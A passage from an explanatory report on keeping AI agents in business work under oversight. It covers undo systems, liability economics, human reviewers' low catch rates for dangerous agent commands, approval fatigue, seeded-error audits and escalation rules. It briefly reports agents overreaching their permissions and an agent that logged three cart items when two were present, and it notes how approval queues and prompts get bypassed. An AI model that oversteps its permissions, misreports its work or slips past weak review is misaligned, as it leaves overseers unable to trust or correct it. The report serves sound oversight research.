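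Some errors are also harder to see. Suppose each check misses 1 percent of the easier half of errors and 19 percent of the harder half. Each check still misses 10 percent overall. But even if neither check influences the other, both miss the same 1.8 percent of errors, because the same errors are hard for both.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes how a whole set of controls can miss the same error. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls, and the unnamed company in their example may be hypothetical. The company's agents closed sales, booked revenue, bought outside services and updated commissions in four separate systems. Every action was permitted in its own system, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded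 the profit margin. Checking larger samples within any one system would not have caught the error sooner, because it was visible only to someone who compared figures across systems.

### Undo and damage limits

The remaining way to reduce the harm from late detection is to make more of the damage reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *GoEX* that an agent act first and a person then judge the result, which they call post-facto validation. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that would produce it. Because the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing, the proposal depends on being able to undo its actions and on limiting the damage from those that can't be undone.

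The GoEx software offers two kinds of undo. In the first, a language model or a developer supplies an opposite command for each action, such as deleting a record that the agent has just created. Other users can keep working, but a command written by a model may be wrong, so GoEx can first try the action and its opposite on a small test copy. The second kind relies on versions. A database holds the agent's change open until a person commits it or rolls it back, and Git, which stores successive versions of files, does the same for documents. This is more reliable than the first kind, but it is slower and again depends on a person.

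For actions that cannot be undone, GoEx limits what the agent can access. A user might let it read e-mail but not send any, and a request that mentions only Slack, a workplace messaging service, gives it no access to the user's bank. With these permission limits, GoEx keeps an important part of upfront control even though it drops advance review of each action.

Patil and colleagues concede that checking results is not always best. They write that tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but that for an audit report, checking the process might be better. Paying invoices is more like the audit report, since the payment record alone does not reveal a wrong amount. Patil and colleagues built a prototype but did not test whether people catch more errors by checking results.

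Later systems try to sort actions before they run. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of that name, which treats a group of related actions as a unit. When an agent books a trip, Atomix reserves the flight and hotel at once because it can cancel them, but holds back the confirmation e-mail until the whole booking has succeeded. The researchers made 30 percent of tool calls fail in a set of 30 simulated retail tasks. Atomix finished 57 percent of the tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most alternatives. Restoring a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53 percent, but it cannot recall a sent e-mail. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

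Atomix protects against tasks that fail partway through, but it does not check whether a completed task was the right one. It would release a wrong payment unless the company added its own check before the final step.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and blocks any action it finds no adequate way to reverse. It was tested with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry, mainly for weaker models on airline tasks. One of the stronger models' scores on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may have been safer than they suggest. But a company that blocked every irreversible action would evidently give up much of the work it bought the agent to do.

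### Which actions have no undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes. The examples in the table are hypothetical and come from accounts payable.

| Class | Tools | Example | What late detection can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Reading an invoice | Nothing to repair |
| Restorable | 31 | Editing a private draft that has a saved earlier version | Full repair |
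| Compensable | 18 | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Limits the loss to the fee |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Paying a supplier who must agree to a refund | Depends on other people |
| Irreversible | 115 | E-mailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger | Can only prevent repeats |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57 percent are labeled irreversible, but the labels are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, also with AI suggestions, and rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each tool.

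Exact restoration in this scheme requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. A backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work already under way, also counts an action as irreversible if reversing it would cost too much.

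Delay can make even a restorable action hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on a colleague's behalf, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's changes and kept the colleague's when the two had edited separate paragraphs. When they had edited the same line, a person had to decide what to keep.

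A company also has to know what the agent did and why. Unless the system records which stored information led to which action, a company that discovers a false supplier record cannot tell which payments relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and reversing outside effects such as payments rarer still. Agents are also unreliable at undoing their mistakes. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small models often repeated an action after its confirmation was lost.

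### Prior rules and later liability

So far the loss per error has meant the total damage, but the company that runs the agent may not bear all of it. Economists of law have studied this problem as a choice between safety rules that apply in advance and liability for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Steven Shavell gives four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

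A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into mathematics. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the party to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But victims sue only with probability *q*, and a party with assets *y* cannot pay more than that. Under liability alone, the party therefore minimises

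*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Suppose a company's agent could do $10 million of harm to outsiders, the company has $2 million, and victims would sue half the time. The company then expects to pay $1 million per accident. A $20,000 test that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point would save society $100,000 on average but the company only $10,000, so the company skips it.

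Courts can correct for missed lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the multiplier as 1/*q*, which would double damages to $20 million in this example. The increase would not help, because the company has only $2 million. Rules that apply in advance do not depend on what the company owns.

For an invoice agent, these conditions mostly favour later correction. The company bears the loss when it overpays, and an underpaid supplier knows whom to contact. The conditions favour it less for an agent that screens job applications. Rejected applicants seldom learn that they lost an interview because of an error, and the harm to each may be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the company could run a faulty agent for years without compensating them.

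Knight's case had both kinds of harm. The firm bore the $460 million loss itself, while the router's trades moved prices against other investors, who would have had trouble tracing their losses to it. Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges under an upfront rule that requires brokers to limit risks to the wider market as well as to themselves (SEC, 2013). But Knight's own loss also shows that having to pay for errors is not enough to prevent them, because the firm had a strong financial reason to avoid the event and had not recognised the risk.

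Either upfront control or later detection can be the better choice, depending on who knows more about the risk. In Shavell's basic model, the regulator cannot tell risky parties from safe ones and must set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. A company's central risk office has the same problem if it sets one payment cap for every department's agent. The departments know their own work better than the risk office does, but the office may know of faults in the underlying model that no department has met yet. Shavell shows that rules become more valuable when the parties underestimate a danger the regulator knows about.

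Liability is often cheaper to enforce than regulation because nobody has to investigate until harm occurs. Shavell (2012) makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* for the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Each case can still be expensive. Shavell (2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

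Liability is only partly comparable to a company's own controls, because it prevents accidents by making people who expect to pay take more care beforehand. An agent has no money to lose, and an audit next month gives it no comparable reason to be careful today. Later detection can encourage such care only in the people who choose the agent's tests and permissions, and only if they are held accountable for the errors. A department that keeps the savings from its agent while a central budget pays for the refunds is in the same position as Shavell's injurer who never gets sued.

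Shavell finds that when liability works only in part, the best policy usually combines it with a standard set in advance, which can be lower than the one needed if rules were used alone. The standard makes those who would otherwise take too little care take more, and liability leads the riskier parties to do more than the standard requires. If injurers can pay very little or almost always escape suit, liability adds nothing and the stricter standard alone is best. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and injurers can always pay in full.

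## Experiments on people who review agents' work

The calculations so far have used assumed catch rates, such as the 83 percent in Lijo's ten-hour example. In recent experiments, people checking AI systems' work stopped at most about 60 percent of the errors, and in the largest experiment they stopped only about one in seven.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester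 approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, which approves or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

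| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automatic check alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. They stopped only six, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to detect.

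With this many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger limitation, because the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer working on a live customer database would presumably read more carefully, although Anthropic reports that its real users also approve nearly all permission prompts.

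Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement omits the share of safe commands that the testers and the automatic check each stopped. This makes the 89 percent hard to judge, because a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is also less certain than the overall rate. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and the announcement doesn't specify whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

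### Catch rates in other kinds of work

People did much better in another experiment with permission prompts, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). During a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 34 participants each had to approve or deny seven that went beyond what the agent should have done. They denied 142 of these 238 requests, or 60 percent. These participants saw a bad request every few prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The difference in results fits the earlier laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

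In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

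The 75 percent task resembled accounts work. The program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants did checks beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 cases. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

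After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns little by asking reviewers whether they are confident. Time spent was a better indicator. Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.8, although part of the difference must be repair time.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had found. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that, with the agent's standard display, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent.

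Experts did not do better in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the altered scores overall, including 29 percent of those that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

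They also objected to 10 percent of the correct scores. If an accurate agent got 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, such reviewers would catch 22 of the errors but also object to 95 correct outputs, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

The experts revised only 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing an altered score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their rating. But these experts had already scored the videos themselves, so keeping their rating was often the right response to a wrong suggestion, whereas a clerk who approves a draft despite knowing it is wrong would let the error through.

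For long documents, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two older trials of scientific peer review, in which people missed most major errors in papers even without AI agents that could have made them complacent. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training helped only modestly.

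In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers an hour with an agent-written research paper and its code. The researchers had planted 36 errors, and four reviewers working without AI help found an average of 0.25 each.

| Task | Reviewers | How common errors were | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, simulated day | 34 participants | 7 in 18 actions | 60% |
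| Answers from a web agent | 12 technology employees | Half of answers | 54% |
| An AI's scores of teaching videos | 12 people with teaching experience | 34 of 120 scores altered | 44% |
| Short Python programs | 36 programmers | Hidden defect in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Scientific papers | 203 and 522 peer reviewers | Nine or ten major errors per paper | About 30% |
| Permission prompts, coding session | 1,053 professional testers | One per session | 13.6% |
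| Agent-written paper and code | 4 reviewers, one hour | 36 errors in one paper | Under 1% |

Long material and rare errors are both associated with low detection rates, but the tasks differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. In most rows, the researchers chose the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) instead counts errors that arose in real work. A person working with a team of agents detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the sub-agents' errors in three experiments. These figures probably understate the person's ability, since agents corrected many errors themselves. The person also made mistakes, and once said that no data existed, after which the lead agent found the files on disk.

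None of these tasks involved paying anyone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates American food benefit payments, but it assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors an AI flags. That rate may be reasonable, since a flag shows reviewers where to look, but the simulation did not test it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering food logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. Passing tests had a similar effect on the programmers, one of whom told Dissanayake and colleagues, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

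Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own view. A clerk who opens a draft payment of $4,200 starts from that figure and looks for reasons to doubt it, while a clerk who reads the purchase order first has something to compare it with. The teaching experts also had something to compare the AI's scores with, but they still missed more than half of the altered scores. No comparison group saw the AI's scores first, so the study can't show how much this helped.

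Reviewers can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means, because an agent works for several minutes or hours while they do something else. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described giving an agent a task, doing other things and coming back only to look at the result. Another described watching YouTube while the agent works. Reviewers who work this way then have to reconstruct what the agent did from a log that may be longer than the work itself.

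*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how often careful users avoid trouble, because users who avoid trouble have no problem to report.

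The fall in the testers' catch rate after 50 prompts is the most direct sign of approval fatigue in these experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports similar signs in field data over a longer period. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another coding agent. Approval rates should also rise if agents improve, so the increase alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But the effort reviewers put into their comments also changed in a way that fits habit better than well-founded trust.

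Reviewing is tiring partly because it adds a task. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help raised programmers' measured workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

Reviewers sometimes leave prompts unread because they choose to save effort, not because their attention lapses. One of Dissanayake's programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort, and in Lijo's model a reviewer with little to lose should check little. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, and some of those approvals may reflect the same choice. The two causes call for different responses from a company, because rest helps a tired reviewer but gives no added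 reason to check to someone who bears none of the loss.

### Whether reviewing weakens the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial control, which described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work and follow the system's state, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. The cases left to them are also the hardest, since the system handles the rest.

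Applying this to agents, they argue that an agent produces more intermediate work than a person can read, so its overseer relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The overseer also does less of the underlying task and gradually loses the skill to judge it. Developers may then treat the overseer's approvals as a sign of success when they train or tune the agent. That would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and overseers would scrutinize the work even less.

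The first step has reasonable support. In the coding experiment, people relied on passing tests, and in the tester experiment, attention fell within a session. On the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, though writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent. Their position paper contains no new experiment, and they describe the training loop as potential.

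Skill matters to review. In Dissanayake's study, self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. But these figures compare different people, in groups as small as six, so they don't show that anyone got worse by supervising agents. To show that, a study would have to measure the same reviewers repeatedly over months, alongside a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise treats applying Bainbridge's argument to software agents as an analogy that nobody has yet tested by measurement.

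The distinction matters because a reviewer whose attention has slipped after 50 prompts may be fine the next morning, but one who has forgotten how to match an invoice by hand needs retraining. If the whole department has forgotten, nobody is left to provide it. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents' capabilities are growing faster than people can adjust. The coding experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 51 percent in the second. They checked no more often than before,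 but they targeted their checks better. Part of the gain may have come from practice, and some participants had begun to suspect a trap.

### Fewer decisions and a limit on the queue

One remedy is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work, such as all of one supplier's invoices, before presenting it for review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's proposed plans but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may not catch more errors, because a user may reject a sound plan just because they want something else.

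Cutting the number of prompts can also backfire, because when a badly written rule replaces a prompt, the person has no chance to block the action. In the experiment on permission policies, some participants first wrote four rules to decide which actions needed their approval. In the initial randomised sample, the 16 people in this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those whom the agent asked every time (95 percent interval: 10 to 40 points). In the full sample, rule-writers also approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them, compared with 40 percent in the other group. This difference doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, because the rules may have already removed the easy cases.

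The case for limiting a reviewer's load is clearer, and Lijo's detection curve can illustrate it. Suppose a clerk can spend seven hours a day on review. The company gets 1,000 invoices a month, or about 48 a working day, so the clerk has 8.75 minutes for each. The agent gets 5 percent of them wrong, and an error takes five minutes to find on average. If the volume grows and the company hires no one else, the clerk has to check each invoice faster.

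| Invoices a day | Minutes for each | Catch rate | Errors arriving a day | Errors escaping a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8.75 | 83% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 96 | 4.4 | 58% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 192 | 2.2 | 35% | 9.6 | 6.2 |

When the volume quadruples, about 15 times as many errors get past the clerk, even though the agent is no less accurate and the clerk works as hard as before.

If an automatic screen could pick out the 48 riskiest of the 192 invoices, and these contained 80 percent of the errors, the clerk could spend 8.75 minutes on each of them and let the rest through. About 3.3 errors a day would go undetected, roughly half as many as when the clerk skims everything.

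Hiring three more clerks to check every invoice properly would cut escaped errors to 1.7 a day. The clerks would work 21 extra hours a day in total. If each escaped error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, they would save about 45 hours a day compared with skimming. Compared with the screen, they would save only about 16 hours, so they would work more hours than they saved. This result depends heavily on how good the screen is, which a company would have to measure with its own invoices.

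The screen's false alarms also take up reviewers' limited time. Jarmak calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 alerts per million harmless actions. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend 333 hours on them and find no errors.

The table is also optimistic because it treats the clerk as equally alert for the first and last invoices of the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a budget that shrinks with each request, so a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer who gets hundreds approves the three-hundredth with little scrutiny. The paper ran its model on real scored data but did not test it on people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of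 the failures of concern.

### Rotation and seeded errors

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shifts. These measures could plausibly help, given how the testers' catch rate fell, but neither paper tests whether a break or a fresh reviewer restores it. With rotation, a clerk who is new to a group of suppliers also may not know what their normal invoices look like.

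Seeing an agent fail can restore a reviewer's attention, perhaps only briefly. Programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A company can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work they review. Published experiments can't provide that figure. As in Anthropic's experiment, the system has to ensure that approving a seeded error has no effect; otherwise, the company will pay any fake invoices that reviewers approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed seeded errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining.

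Such a test needs more seeds than a company might expect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether staff understand what AI has built, calculates that 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of audits would fail (1 − 0.75¹⁷). But even a good clerk sometimes misses a seed, so the company needs to estimate the share of seeds the clerk catches. With one seed each working day, it has about 20 results after a month. If the clerk catches 14, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent. Narrowing that to about ten points either way takes around 80 seeds, or four months.

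The choice of errors also matters. If every seed is a swapped digit, the test measures only whether the clerk notices swapped digits. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. People may miss different kinds of errors than AI reviewers do, but an accounts department would do well to include missing credits among its seeds, along with wrong amounts.

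Frequent seeding also makes clerks look better at catching errors than they would be without it. A clerk who knows about the seeds may read more carefully, which is welcome, but the measured rate then applies only while the seeding continues. Seeds also make errors more common, and so easier to find.

### Tools for reviewers

Better tools can help reviewers find errors, though the results so far are mixed. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, four other reviewers had an audit agent that could search the research records and answer questions about them. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors per person in the hour, compared with 0.25 in the group without the agent. Of the 33 problems they reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group.

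The difference is large, but the experiment was very small, and even with the tool each reviewer found only about a tenth of the 36 errors. The comparison group could not use any AI tools, so the result doesn't show that the audit agent works better than an ordinary chatbot with access to the same files, which many reviewers would use in practice.

A redesigned display helped less in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, or two more correct judgments out of 48.

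The averages imply that even this small gain came from fewer rejections of correct answers. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. They suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

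Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the agent's may work better than giving them a richer display. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people used AI advice. Steps that made people think before accepting the advice reduced over-reliance, which explanations had not done. An accounts system could ask the clerk to enter the amount from the purchase order before it shows the agent's draft. This would take time on every invoice, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike such systems, so some clerks would probably look for a way around it.

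Deadlines can undo the benefit. In a 2024 study of pathologists' work that Jarmak also cites, time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent.

### Authority to stop the agent

A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. Knight's staff saw the positions building up within minutes but had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work they review, and that companies should drop output targets that penalize careful checking. A clerk with a quota of 192 invoices a day has a strong reason not to spend extra time on any one of them.

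The advice on authority comes from engineering practice and past failures, not from experiments that compare reviewers with and without authority. For example, Jarmak built a queue to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit later found ways around it, including scripts that kept running when a required component was missing.

Jarmak therefore recommends sending a real rejection through the system to see whether the work stops. The company also has to decide what to pause during a review. Pausing the whole agent means one doubtful invoice holds up hundreds of good ones, but if nothing is paused, the payment may go out before the clerk rejects it.

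## Tests of automatic screening and escalation

A clerk with limited time for review does more good by checking the doubtful invoices first. Selective automation tries to identify doubtful cases by estimating how likely the agent's work on each one is to be right. Cases with high scores go through without review, and the rest go to a person. The company has to decide how low a score must be to justify that person's time.

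### When to escalate

Suppose an escaped error costs $200, a review costs $4, and reviewers catch every error they see. If an invoice has a probability *p* of being wrong, letting it through costs 200 × *p* dollars on average. Review is cheaper when

200 × *p* > 4, which means *p* > 2 percent

In general, the company should escalate a case when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this cutoff minimizes the average cost if the estimated probabilities are accurate.

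In a batch of 1,000 invoices, for example, 700 might have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, 200 a 3 percent chance and 100 a 20 percent chance.

| Policy | Reviews | Total cost if reviewers catch every error | Total cost if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $5,900 | $5,900 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | $4,000 | $6,950 |
| Review those above 2% | 300 | $1,900 | $4,500 |
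| Review those above 4% | 100 | $2,300 | $4,300 |

If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each review saves half as much, so the cutoff doubles to 4 percent. Reviewing everything then costs more than reviewing nothing. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, who stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, the cutoff would be 14 percent.

A company therefore has to know what its reviews achieve. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes counting four results separately: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes on a case that remains unclear. Changing something that was right reduces the value of a review and raises the cutoff further.

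The rule also depends on an accurate score. If the score understates the risk by three percentage points, invoices with a 5 percent chance of error score 2 percent and skip review. The company then loses an average of $10 per invoice to save $4 on review.

### Financial documents at a fixed error limit

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a study by employees of the Singapore bank OCBC, tested how much a company could approve automatically with a good score. Two models that can read images, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemini family, extracted fields such as dates and totals from three public collections of documents. The models got only 52 to 64 percent of the fields right, too few to accept everything automatically.

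The table shows the share of fields that each method could approve while keeping errors among the approved fields at or below 5 percent. Ranges cover the two models.

| Method | Real invoices | Computer-generated invoices | Advertising order forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five readings by one model | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.2% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–1.5% |
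| Combined score | 21% | 62–67% | 26–36% |
| Combined score, choosing between both models' readings | 28% | 68% | 41% |

The models' stated confidence was almost useless because it was often just as high when they were wrong. Asking the same model five times did not help either, since it often returned the same wrong value all five times.

The combined score uses 34 measurements in three groups. The perception measurements cover how legible the value is, including how sharp the image is and whether a separate text-recognition program reads the same characters. The layout measurements compare the value's position with where that field appeared on similar earlier documents. The validation measurements cover whether the value satisfies rules, such as net plus tax equalling the total, and whether the second model found the same value. A statistical model trained on documents with known answers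 turns the measurements into a probability. Jin and colleagues then use a separate set of labelled documents to choose a cutoff that should keep errors below the limit.

In one example, Gemini mistook the print date in a footer for the document's issue date and reported 99.5 percent confidence. The combined score for that answer was 8 percent, because issue dates seldom appear in footers. Qwen's answer, which was correct, scored 94 percent.

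A 5 percent limit would still be too loose for the company with $200 errors. Out of 1,000 fields from real invoices, the best method would approve 281, of which about 14 could be wrong. Those errors would cost $2,800, while checking all 281 by hand would cost $1,124 at $4 each. The manual check would probably cost less, since one field takes less time than a whole invoice. A stricter limit would reduce the approved share, but Jin and colleagues do not report one.

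Like Ramp's accuracy figure, the 28 percent is a share of fields, so the straight-through rate for whole invoices would probably be lower. Lonkar recommends separate limits for critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, so that accurate supplier names can't offset errors that lead to wrong payments.

### Models that decide when to escalate

A company can also let the agent decide whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. Each model first predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

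In most runs, the model also received a hint with a known accuracy. For example, the hint might be that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hints, the researchers could estimate how accurate each model's prediction had to be before the model acted on half of the cases.

This level was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the estimate was above 100 percent because they escalated most cases even when the hint was very reliable. Neither size nor model family predicted the level. At $4 a review and $200 an error, the right level would be 98 percent, so GPT-5-mini would act alone on many cases it should escalate. Newer models will have different levels, so a company would have to measure again.

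Without the hint, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 66 percent of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and a true accuracy of 78 percent. But its estimates were too low by up to 38 percentage points on loans and too high by up to 27 points on offensive comments.

Instructions helped some models more than others. The researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, this raised the share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent. Extended reasoning alone had no effect, but combining it with the instruction raised the share to 79 percent. GPT-5-mini went from 65 to 87 percent with both.

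Training on worked examples did much better. In each example, the model took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in every test except one borderline case, even for films, which the training had left out.

However, when the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent, and the model made up accuracy figures for the calculation. The training had taught it to apply the escalation rule, but not to identify when it was likely to be wrong. A company would still need a reliable probability from another source, such as the combined score for documents.

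### Content moderation

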